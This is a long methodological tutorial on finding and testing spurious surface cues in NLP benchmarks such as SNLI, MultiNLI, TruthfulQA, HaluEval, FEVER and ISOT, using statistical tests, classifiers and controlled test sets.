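A single word has less than a 1% probability of reaching a z above 2.3 by chance. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so that cut-off would flag about 280 of them even if none were connected to the label. Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested. This lowers the probability cut-off for each word to about 1 in 2.8 million, which corresponds to a z of about 5.

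The table compares two invented words from a dataset in which the three labels are equally common. One occurs 400 times, 184 of them (46%) in contradictions, and the other occurs 10 times, 8 of them (80%) in contradictions.

| Measure | 400 occurrences, 46% | 10 occurrences, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| LMI (using counts instead of probabilities) | 59 | 7 |
| LF-LMI | 1.68 | 1.82 |
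| z | 5.4 | 3.1 |

For the common word, the standard deviation is √(0.222/400), or 0.0236. The observed share is 0.127 above one third, so z is 5.4, which passes the threshold. The rare word's share is much further from one third, but its standard deviation is 0.149, so its z is only 3.1. PMI ranks the rare word above the common one, and LF-LMI does too, by a narrow margin.

The z-test relies on the bell curve, which is a good approximation for 400 occurrences but a poor one for 10. It gives a probability of about 0.0009 for the rare word's skew, while the exact probability of at least 8 contradictions in 10 is 0.0034, nearly four times as high. Neither figure is near the threshold, so the result is the same here. A word with 10 occurrences could not pass even if all 10 were contradictions. The test therefore misses rare cues, and a dataset can contain many of them.

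The z-score is good at finding common words with a mild skew toward one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. "For" and "to" fit the workers' habit of making a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose. A PMI ranking would place them far below words like "nobody".

A high z is strong evidence of a skew, but the skew itself may be small. Calculated from Román Jaimes's counts, z is about 33 for "in the" and about 34 for "no one". But "in the" is a weak cue that appears in tens of thousands of hypotheses, while "no one" occurs only 733 times, 93% of them in contradictions. It is therefore best to report p̂ and n alongside z.

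The same is true of other significance tests. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, applied a chi-square test, which compares the shares of all three labels at once, to the five most common subject nouns and five most common main verbs in SNLI's hypotheses. For "is", the p-value was below 10⁻⁸⁰, although the share of contradictions was only 4 percentage points below the expected third. "Sitting" was much more skewed, with 54% contradiction and only 16% neutral. Nguyen checked only these ten words, so the test could not have found "nobody" or "sleeping".

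These tests also assume that occurrences are independent. That assumption fails when one prolific worker keeps reusing a favourite phrase, or when a word appears twice in the same item, which Gardner and colleagues count as two occurrences. Both make the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting each word at most once per item prevents the double counting, and checking that the skew holds across several writers guards against one person's habits.

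### Why more data makes a bias easier to see

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of a biased writer to show why a larger dataset doesn't dilute such biases.

Suppose there are two labels, true and false, and that claims containing "not" come to a writer's mind equally often with each label. Whenever the writer thinks of a true claim containing "not", there is a probability r that they discard it and start again. Out of 200 such claims, the writer keeps all 100 false ones and, on average, 100(1 − r) of the true ones. The share of false claims among those with "not" is then

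p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is one half, and with r = 1 every claim containing "not" is false. Putting this share into the formula for z, with p₀ = 1/2, gives an expected value of

z = √n · r / (2 − r)

If the writer discards a fifth of the counterexamples, p is 0.556 and z is √n/9. It reaches 5 when √n is 45, or after about 2,000 occurrences. The same calculation for other values of r gives:

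| Share of counterexamples discarded (r) | Resulting share of the favoured label | Occurrences needed for z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 38,025 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 9,025 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 2,025 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 225 |

Collecting more claims from the same writers reduces the random noise but not the skew. A bias too weak to detect in a small dataset becomes detectable in a large one, and a model trained on the large one has more examples to learn it from.

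Gardner and colleagues use the model because it reproduces the kind of skew researchers keep finding, and they don't suggest that people really write this way. With three labels, if the writer discards a share r of the items with each of the other two labels, the favoured label's share is 1/(3 − 2r). The word with 46% contradictions in the earlier example therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.41.

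The number of flagged words depends heavily on a dataset's size. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training data, far fewer words passed the threshold, although the writers and their habits were the same. Comparing two datasets by their number of flagged words therefore requires cutting the larger one to the size of the smaller. Hiring more writers reduces the skew only if their biases differ, and shared instructions push many writers toward the same biases.

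### The assumption behind the test

The choice of p₀ assumes that no single word should predict the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task a "competency problem" if this holds for every simple feature, and argue that tasks requiring language understanding are competency problems. "Amazing", for example, occurs more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the review by how its words combine. On this view, every word the test flags is an artifact by definition. Some researchers disagree, because certain words do go with certain labels in ordinary text. It is therefore safer to treat the flagged words as words to inspect.

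p₀ should be the label's actual share of the dataset, which is 1/3 only when the three labels are equally common. In FEVER's training data, a word unrelated to the label would still have about 55% of its occurrences in supported claims. A test against 1/3 would typically flag any such word that occurs 120 or more times as a cue for Supported.

### Many weak cues at once

Checking words one at a time doesn't show how well they predict the label together. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues measured this in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024) on 19 benchmarks covering entailment, moral judgement, spatial and legal reasoning, and other subjects. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for each label and adds up the weights. The features were mostly n-grams, here single words and pairs of adjacent words. Unlike a hypothesis-only baseline, the classifier's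 input included words from the whole prompt, but almost no information about their order.

Because the benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the accuracy and Pₑ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For instance, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 67% on SNLI, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5.

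Kappa was above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks, a level that by convention counts as small but detectable agreement. It was above 0.6 on SpaceNLI, an entailment benchmark about spatial relations, and on Corporate Lobbying, a set of legal questions. The scores generally fell when Pacchiardi and colleagues gave less weight to words common across the dataset. They expected this because common words are often the ones that correlate with a label, as "for" and "to" do in SNLI.

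One of the thirteen feature sets contained only measures of readability and vocabulary diversity, with no n-grams. It did best on the validation data for nine of the benchmarks, including the entailment benchmarks ANLI and WANLI. Any surface cue in those benchmarks may therefore lie more in the general style of the text than in particular words.

A low kappa doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a classifier that adds up weights can't use a word whose link to the label depends on another word. For instance, it would learn nothing from Feng and colleagues' pairs of code words. It also has no feature for whether a word appears in both the premise and the hypothesis.

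### Comparing the premise with the hypothesis

Word overlap between the two texts is a well-known cue that a list of single words can't reveal. Every word in "The doctor paid the actor" appears in "The doctor was paid by the actor", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will get this pair wrong but still do well on MultiNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label is entailment, and only 261 with the same overlap but a different label.

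The rule is therefore right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could also learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases without understanding either sentence. Without those pairs, the overlap rule is right 94% of the time. Pairs with full overlap make up less than 1% of MultiNLI, but partial overlap is much more common and also correlates with entailment.

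The z-test only needs a feature that is either present or absent, so it can handle overlap as easily as words. A numeric feature like length first has to become a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hypothesis has more than 12 words. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) computes z for words, bigrams, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two texts' lengths, overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT model, which cover some cues that nobody has identified.

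Researchers have to think of the remaining features themselves, and a new subject may need new ones. For *FinNLI*, an entailment benchmark based on company reports and earnings calls, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) added the number and density of financial terms in the hypothesis.

### Having a language model propose the patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, gave the job of thinking up features to a language model. Their system, also called UNMASK, searches a dataset in several steps. They ran it on a sample of 5,000 pairs from MultiNLI:

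1. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. For each one, it also writes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidate rules.
2. The system removes near-duplicates. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After a further merging of similar rules, 172 were left.
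3. A program runs every rule on all 5,000 pairs and tests on 70% of them whether any label is more common when the rule is true.
4. Rules that pass have to pass again on the other 30%. The system then drops rules that are too broad or predict too poorly, groups those that tend to fire together, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

Step 3 uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly and so avoids the bell curve's inaccuracy for rare patterns. The correction for multiple tests is also milder than Bonferroni's, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rules rather than the chance of any false alarm. In this run it accepted p-values up to about 0.004, more than 10,000 times Gardner and colleagues' cut-off. The rare word in the earlier example would have narrowly passed, which is why the second test on separate data matters.

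Four of the ten rules show the range of what the system found:

| Rule | Label | Matching pairs with that label | That label's pairs that match | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words overlap | entailment | 54% | 38.7% | 3.18 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 53% | 31.6% | 2.86 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 83% | 1.0% | 10.01 |
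| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 60% | 9.1% | 3.26 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of the label among pairs that match a rule by its odds among pairs that don't. For the negation rule, contradictions make up 53% of the pairs that match and about 28% of those that don't, which gives odds of 1.13 and 0.40 and a ratio of about 2.8. A high ratio can come from very few pairs. The rule about "always" and "never" had the highest ratio and ranked first overall, but its percentages imply that it matched only about six of the 1,500 pairs in the second test.

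All ten rules concern negation and absolute words, overlap, or length, which researchers already knew to be cues in MultiNLI. Rediscovering these cues shows that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that the system would find unknown cues in a new dataset, because GPT-4o's training data may well include the papers that describe the known ones.

A comparison on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, is more informative. PMI's top ten words were all insults. UNMASK's rules included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. They covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's makers had marked, although UNMASK had no access to those marks. Discovery is also cheap, at about $2.40 in model fees for the MultiNLI run.

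Code is better than a description because it lets anyone check exactly what the program counted. For instance, the negation rule matches only lower-case words with a space on each side, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" before a full stop, and understates how common negation is.

A rule can also pass every test because it describes the task itself. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench2, which contains preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. In the safety part, whenever a prompt involved personal information and the answer contained a refusal, that answer was the preferred one. Refusing may be what a safety test should reward in such cases, so the statistics alone can't show whether the rule is a shortcut. Finding out whether a trained model relies on a rule takes a separate experiment.

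In another part of RewardBench2, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules survived. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this part may have no surface cues, or may have cues that their rules can't express. Topic and writing style, for example, are hard to capture in a line of code.

Cleaning the text before counting words can remove some cues. Gardner and colleagues, like many researchers, removed punctuation and split the text at spaces, which discards any information in the formatting. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examines a related task, distinguishing machine-written text from human-written text. It reports that in the parts of the benchmarks built from arXiv papers, the strongest cue was whitespace left over from how the makers had collected the human documents. Counting words would not reveal that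 cue, so it is worth running at least one search on the raw files before cleaning them.

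## Auditing a true/false benchmark from the wording of its answers

TruthfulQA is a good worked example because it was checked both before and after a repair. Researchers found shortcuts in the multiple-choice version, its makers released a new version without them, and further checks found different shortcuts in the new one. All of these checks used only the answers, with the question hidden.

### Guessing the answer in the original version

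Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for free-form answers. To recognise a correct reply in any phrasing, they wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another. The multiple-choice version reuses these answers, with one true answer among several false ones, so the paraphrases become a clue to which answer is true.

In January 2025, two researchers published an analysis of 256 of these questions and described two tricks for guessing. The first is to eliminate any answer that implies another, because if it were true, both would be, and only one answer can be correct. For "Can water be turned into wine?", one answer is that Jesus did it and another is that miracles allow it. Both imply a third answer, that water can be turned into wine, so a guesser can discard them and choose between the remaining two.

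The second trick is to pick the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. In five of the six answers you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The correct answer is the sixth, in which nothing happens.

Random guessing gets 22.4% of the questions right, while always picking the odd one out gets 73%. The researchers also combined the two tricks by finding which answers each one leaves and guessing from the smaller set. Based on their own labelling of the questions, this would get 79.6% right, when the best published score was 80.8%. When a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied both tricks without seeing the questions, the combined rule got 66.6%.

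They later added a correction after a colleague found a logical flaw in their first version of the elimination trick. They did not relabel the questions, so the 79.6% may be slightly too high. The 66.6% is the safer figure because it is the accuracy of a program they ran.

In response, TruthfulQA introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, so there is no odd one out. Each false answer was picked by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length.

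They also argued that most earlier scores were still valid, because nearly all the models they tested did better with two answers than with the longer list. If models had been exploiting the extra answers, capable ones should have done better with the list. This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing gets 50% with two answers and only 22.4% with the list. A model could therefore use the odd-one-out trick fairly often and still score higher with two answers.

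### Six features of an answer

Namjoo and colleagues audited the two-answer version with a classifier that uses only six numbers about each answer. The table lists all six and gives averages for the four where the difference between true and false answers is easiest to interpret.

| Feature | What the program computes | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading negation | whether the answer opens with a phrase like "No," or "There is no" | 25% | 6% |
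| Negation count | occurrences of 14 words, including "not" and "nothing" | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Hedging rate | phrases like "probably" or "often", per word | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Word count | number of words | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Average word length | mean length of the words | – | – |
| Word variety | different words divided by all words | – | – |

The makers tried to match true and false answers in length and mostly succeeded. Their average lengths differ by less than one word, but true answers contain more than three times as many negations as false ones.

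The audit has six steps:

1. Compute the six features for each of the 1,580 answers (790 pairs).
2. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all six on the same scale.
3. Fit a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is true.
4. Measure accuracy and AUC with five-fold cross-validation, always keeping the two answers to a question in the same fold.
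5. Swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeat the audit, many times over, to see what scores chance produces.
6. Resample whole pairs to see how much the result depends on which questions are in the benchmark.

The logistic regression in step 3 turns the standardised features z₁ to z₆ into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁z₁ + … + β₆z₆))

Training sets the constant b and the six weights β. A positive weight means that a higher value of its feature makes the answer look more true.

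The classifier reached an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715. It judges each answer without seeing the other, so 68.9% is the share of single answers it labels correctly, not the share of questions for which it would pick the right answer from the pair. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was lower, at 66.9%, but add that the two figures measure different things. Unlike the classifier, the leaderboard's models see the question. The comparison is also of little use for judging strong models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to human performance on the two-answer version when it came out.

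### Statistics that respect the pairs

The two answers to a question are usually about the same thing, often share words, and always have opposite labels. Steps 4 to 6 all have to account for this.

In step 5, a coin flip for each question determines whether its "true" and "false" labels are swapped. This removes any link between wording and truth but leaves each question with one true and one false answer. Shuffling all 1,580 labels freely would give some questions two true answers, so the resulting chance scores would apply to a differently built dataset.

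Namjoo and colleagues repeated the audit on 10,000 such relabellings. The AUC averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real AUC of 0.715 is almost 13 standard deviations above what chance produces. The p-value is 0.0001, the smallest that 10,000 relabellings can give. (The usual formula adds one to both the number of relabellings that match the real score and the total, so even with no matches the result is 1/10,001.)

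Step 6 is a bootstrap. The program draws 790 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 790, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUC for that sample and repeats this many times. For TruthfulQA, the middle 95% of these AUCs run from 0.688 to 0.738. Drawing single answers instead of pairs would treat the benchmark as 1,580 unrelated items and misstate the uncertainty.

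### Which features do the work

To find out which features matter, Namjoo and colleagues reran the audit with some of them removed. Without the negation count, the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.641. Removing only the leading negation changed almost nothing, because an answer that opens with "No" also has a higher negation count, which the classifier can use instead. When they removed both, the AUC fell to 0.592. Overlapping features like these have to be removed as a group, or the audit will underestimate how much they matter.

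Nearly all of the negation cue comes from three words:

| Word | True answers containing it | False answers containing it | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 195 | 49 | 9.3 |
| "nothing" | 61 | 0 | 7.8 |
| "not" | 96 | 38 | 5.0 |

The last column gives the z-score for these counts from Gardner and colleagues' test, with an expected share of one half. All three words score about 5 or more, the threshold for SNLI's much larger vocabulary. Other negations, such as "never" (7 and 6) and "cannot" (13 and 10), are nearly balanced. Adding 13 words like "without", "unable" and "rarely" to the list barely changed the AUC, so the short list isn't missing much.

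Hedging matters little because it is so rare. At the rates in the first table, roughly one true answer in 20 contains a hedge.

### What a language model adds

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on half of the two-answer version, again without the questions, and it picked the true answer for 83% of the other half. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did about as well. The researchers remark that cutting the answers to two may even have made them easier to tell apart.

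Some of the 83% may come from facts the model had already learned, such as that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system. The AUC of 0.715 comes from wording alone, but only from wording that the six features can capture. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3-4B was given both answers to choose between. Subtracting the model's score before training, as Brown and colleagues do, would help separate what it had already learned from what it learned from the benchmark.

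### The same six features on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks, treating each as a two-label task. They computed the features from the hypothesis for entailment benchmarks and from the claim for fact-checking benchmarks. The table shows most of the results.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | hallucinated answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
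| MedHallu | hallucinated medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two answers | misconceptions | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | entailment | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| SelfCheckGPT | hallucinated text | 72.7% | 0.580 |
| FEVER | fact-checking | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| ANLI | entailment | 53.0% | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | fact-checking | 58.3% | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | science questions | 75.0% | 0.542 |
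| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| RTE | entailment | 48.7% | 0.500 |

This ranks the datasets by how well six particular features work on them, not by how many shortcuts they contain. The features were designed with TruthfulQA in mind. None of them would detect "sleeping" or "cat" in SNLI, and their negation list lacks phrases like "failed to" and "refused to", which were among the best cues in FEVER. SNLI and FEVER therefore appear to have relatively few shortcuts here, although classifiers that read the hypothesis or claim alone do far better than chance on both.

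The size of the dataset also matters. RTE's AUC is exactly at chance, but the audit covered only 277 texts, and the 95% range runs from 0.435 to 0.571. A cue as strong as ANLI's could go unnoticed in a sample that small. In the larger PIQA dataset, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, the AUC of 0.509 is significantly different from chance (p = 0.021), but the difference is far too small to matter.

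### Length as a cue for hallucination

HaluEval's score is almost entirely due to its hallucinated answers being much longer than its correct ones. Without the features for word count, word length and word variety, the AUC drops from 0.973 to 0.544. The two researchers who analysed the original TruthfulQA also found that, even without a classifier, calling every HaluEval answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which saw the question as well as the answer, was right 62.6% of the time.

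*HaluEval* filtered the hallucinated answers that ChatGPT had generated to select the more difficult ones. This filtering evidently did not control for length. An answer that is hard for a language model to recognise as false can still be easy to classify by its length alone.

Other benchmarks can inherit the problem. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, along with their labels, directly from HaluEval. On those examples, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971. Because the two benchmarks share these examples, a hallucination detector's results on them are not independent.

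MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical research abstract with a false answer written by a language model. Word count alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.710, well below the 0.821 for all six features, so shortening the false answers would still leave much of the wording cue.

Length can also get into the labels through the grading. Researchers often have a model answer questions and then label each answer automatically by comparing it with a short reference answer. A common measure for this is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference has two words and an answer of n words contains both, the score is

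F = 2 · (2/n) · 1 / (2/n + 1) = 4 / (n + 2)

*The Illusion of Progress* examines the practice of labelling an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Under this rule, a correct 11-word answer passes with a score of 0.31, while a correct 12-word answer fails with 0.29. The rule therefore labels long answers false because of their length, which makes any detector that responds to length look better than it is.

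In one test, a detector based on how improbable a model's answer is according to that model had an AUC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels, but only 0.584 with labels from a language model that judged whether the answer was correct. People who checked 200 of the answers agreed with the language model's labels much more often than with ROUGE-L's, although the sample was chosen to include many cases where the two methods disagreed.

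### When the source gives away the label

Six features of the wording would be a poor tool for auditing a dataset whose true and false items come from different sources. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited ISOT, a widely used corpus of real and fake news. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Many papers report accuracy above 98% on it.

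Verma started with the fields that accompany each article. The two classes share no subject labels ("worldnews" appears only on real articles, for example, and "left-news" only on fake ones), so a classifier given only the subject was right every time. "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

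Removing all three leaks lowered the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and the classifier still scored 0.926. The most useful words included "said" and the names of weekdays for real news, and "video" and "featured image" for fake news. These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of websites, which appear throughout the text, so no list of banned words would remove them.

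Verma checked the program by running it with randomly shuffled labels, which gave an AUC of 0.497. This rules out a bug that leaks the labels, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between shortcuts and labels.

Verma also trained classifiers on ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements labelled by fact-checkers. AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none of the three classifiers was as accurate as always answering "real". The subject labels and the telltale words are better reasons than this result to distrust the high scores on ISOT. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, and it is often impossible to tell from a short statement alone whether it is true.

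### Reading accuracy when the labels are unbalanced

OpenBookQA has the second-highest accuracy in the table of audits but one of the lowest AUCs. Only one of the four options for each question is correct, so a classifier that calls every option wrong is right 75% of the time, exactly the accuracy obtained with the six features. SelfCheckGPT's 72.7% accuracy is also about the same as its majority baseline.

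In both VitaminC and BoolQ, the effect of length showed up in AUC but not in accuracy. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the three length-related features on VitaminC, AUC fell from 0.550 to 0.503, so almost all of the weak cue was gone, but accuracy stayed at 58.3%. On BoolQ, removing the same features lowered AUC from 0.525 to 0.500, while accuracy rose slightly.

F1 has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how common each label is. Verma trained a classifier on some of ISOT's subjects and tested it on others, and F1 dropped from 0.991 to 0.807. Roughly three quarters of that drop came from a change in label proportions rather than a failure to generalise. Fake articles made up 46% of the original test data and only 12% of the new test data, and with the original proportions restored, F1 was 0.943.

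AUC avoids this problem, but it measures only how well the scores rank the articles, not whether the cut-off for flagging them is sensible. The same classifier had an AUC of 0.987 on the new subjects, yet about 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were real. AUC is therefore suitable for auditing a dataset, where the aim is to find out whether the wording carries information, but it is not enough for judging a detector that somebody intends to use.

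### Splitting near-identical items with opposite labels

An AUC well below 0.5 is a warning sign. A classifier that scores 0.4 on enough data has learned a real pattern, but its predictions are reversed, often because of how the researcher split the data.

FEVER-Symmetric is a small test set that Schuster and colleagues built to remove the wording cues in FEVER. Most of its claims have a near-identical twin with the opposite label. For example, one claim gives a founding date as 1971 and its twin gives 1991. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) used 316 of the claims to test a new way of combining BERT's word representations into a sentence representation. They expected every method to stay at chance because the classifiers saw only the claims, but two standard methods scored 0.425 and 0.402.

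The researchers traced this to their cross-validation, which had not kept twins in the same fold. With five folds, twins land in different folds about 80% of the time. The classifier then trains on one twin and is tested on the other. BERT represents them almost identically, so the classifier gives the second twin the label of the first, which is always wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training claim would be wrong on the 80% of twins that were split up and right on about half of the rest, for an accuracy of around 10%.

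The dataset doesn't list which claims are twins, so Konior and colleagues reconstructed the pairs. They matched each claim with the most similar claim of the opposite label, and counted the two as twins if they shared at least 60% of their combined vocabulary. This gave 114 pairs and left 88 claims unpaired.

| Method | All claims | Claims with a twin | Claims without a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the words | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.601 |
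| BERT's summary of the sentence | 0.402 | 0.332 | 0.594 |
| The new method | 0.509 | 0.445 | 0.662 |

The 60% cut-off is arbitrary, and other values would have given between 168 and 292 claims with a twin. Still, a gap of about 0.25 between two parts of the same dataset is hard to explain any other way.

In the last row of the table, Konior and colleagues' method scores below chance on the claims with a twin and clearly above chance on the others. These deviations cancel out in the overall AUC, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the method "correctly stays at chance". An overall AUC near 0.5 is not enough to show that a classifier found nothing.

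The remedy is to keep twins in the same fold, as in step 4 of the TruthfulQA audit. Splitting twins with opposite labels across folds makes the score too low, while splitting duplicates with the same label, like the repeated articles in ISOT, makes it too high. Searching for near-duplicates before dividing any dataset is worthwhile, because its makers may not have recorded which items belong together.

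### Is negation a fair cue?

Most of TruthfulQA's wording cue comes from "no", "not" and "nothing". These words can reasonably be defended, because questions about misconceptions naturally call for denials, and someone who knew all the facts would also give many of them.

Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate in these answers, but rightly argue that it shouldn't reveal so much about which answers are true in a benchmark used as a general measure of truthfulness. A system can choose the denial every time just because TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, without using any facts about lakes or coughing. To distinguish that system from one that has learned the facts, the benchmark needs questions where the denial is wrong. It has some, but 80% of the 244 answers that contain "no" are true.

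The cue seems to come from the subject matter and the form of the questions. When Namjoo and colleagues pruned the benchmark to 476 pairs with weaker cues, only 6 of the 22 questions on superstitions survived, compared with 14 of the 16 on misquotations. The answer to a superstition question is often "nothing happens", while the answer to a misquotation question has to give a person's name or the right words. Namjoo and colleagues also banned yes/no questions from a separate set of ordinary factual questions, because when a yes/no question is about a misconception, the true answer tends to be the negated one.

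Without the two negation features, the classifier still has an AUC of 0.592 and labels 58.2% of the answers correctly, using only hedging, length and variety of words. This needs explaining even if negation is considered entirely fair, because misconceptions give no obvious reason for true and false answers to differ in those ways. An audit of this kind of benchmark should therefore report the AUC both with and without negation.

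## Testing whether a trained model follows the shortcut

A model could use a cue in its dataset, but it doesn't need to if it has learned to compare the premise with the hypothesis. Checking whether a particular model uses the cue requires testing the model itself. The weakest tests compare its scores on existing items. Stronger tests use new items on which following the cue gives the wrong answer.

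### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into "easy" items, which it labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it did not. They then trained three leading entailment models of the time on whole pairs from the original training data and compared the models' accuracy on the two subsets (in percent; the MultiNLI columns use the matched test set).

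| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, but these figures aren't enough to show that. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard item wrong, but DIIN got nearly three quarters of SNLI's hard items right. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, they probably contain more labelling mistakes, because a wrong label is less likely to agree with the cue.

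The hard subset also contains cues. If "no" signals contradiction, the classifier correctly labels most contradictions containing "no", and they go into the easy subset. In the hard subset, "no" then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue against contradiction.

Pacchiardi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 44 large language models from 11 developers, using their n-gram classifiers to divide the items. On the nine benchmarks where the classifiers had a kappa above 0.2, they tested whether each developer's models were more accurate on the items the classifiers got right. After correction for multiple tests, no developer's result reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-values were 0.059 for Meta and OpenAI, 0.089 for Mistral AI and Writer, and 0.158 or higher for the other seven.

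Pacchiardi and colleagues call this inconclusive, and point out that the items their classifiers got right may just be easier. They doubt that explanation because only some developers' models show the pattern. But many of the other developers had only two models in the study, tested on five benchmarks, which is too little data to detect a small effect. By comparison, OpenAI had 18 models, tested on at least a dozen benchmarks. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is also weak evidence about current ones.

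### One word at a time

A more direct test is to give a trained model a single word and see which label it predicts. Gardner and colleagues, who proposed the z-test for suspicious words, did this with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after it was trained on SNLI. To test "nobody", for example, they gave the model one input with "nobody" as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and another with an empty premise and "nobody" as the hypothesis. They averaged the probability of contradiction over the two inputs.

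They took every word that occurred at least 20 times and assigned it to the label for which its z-score was highest. For each label, they then compared the 50 highest-scoring words with the 50 lowest-scoring. A model that had learned nothing from individual words would assign the label about the same probability for both groups. Instead, the model's probability was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

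For RoBERTa trained on RTE, which has roughly a hundredth of SNLI's data, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the smaller dataset is the likely reason, although the two experiments also used different models.

Difficulty can't explain these results, since a single word has no correct label. But the model had never seen single-word inputs in training, and the word was the only information it had. In a full pair, the other words may outweigh the cue, and a shift of 15 points will often be too small to change the model's answer. The test shows that the model has learned the association, but not how often the association decides its answer on a real item.

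### Sentences where word overlap misleads

In HANS, a test set for entailment models, the cue points to the wrong answer in half of the items. McCoy and colleagues built it around three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI, each a special case of the one before:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
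| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

The second and third rules are even more reliable in MultiNLI than the first. Each gives the right answer for about 95% of the training pairs it applies to.

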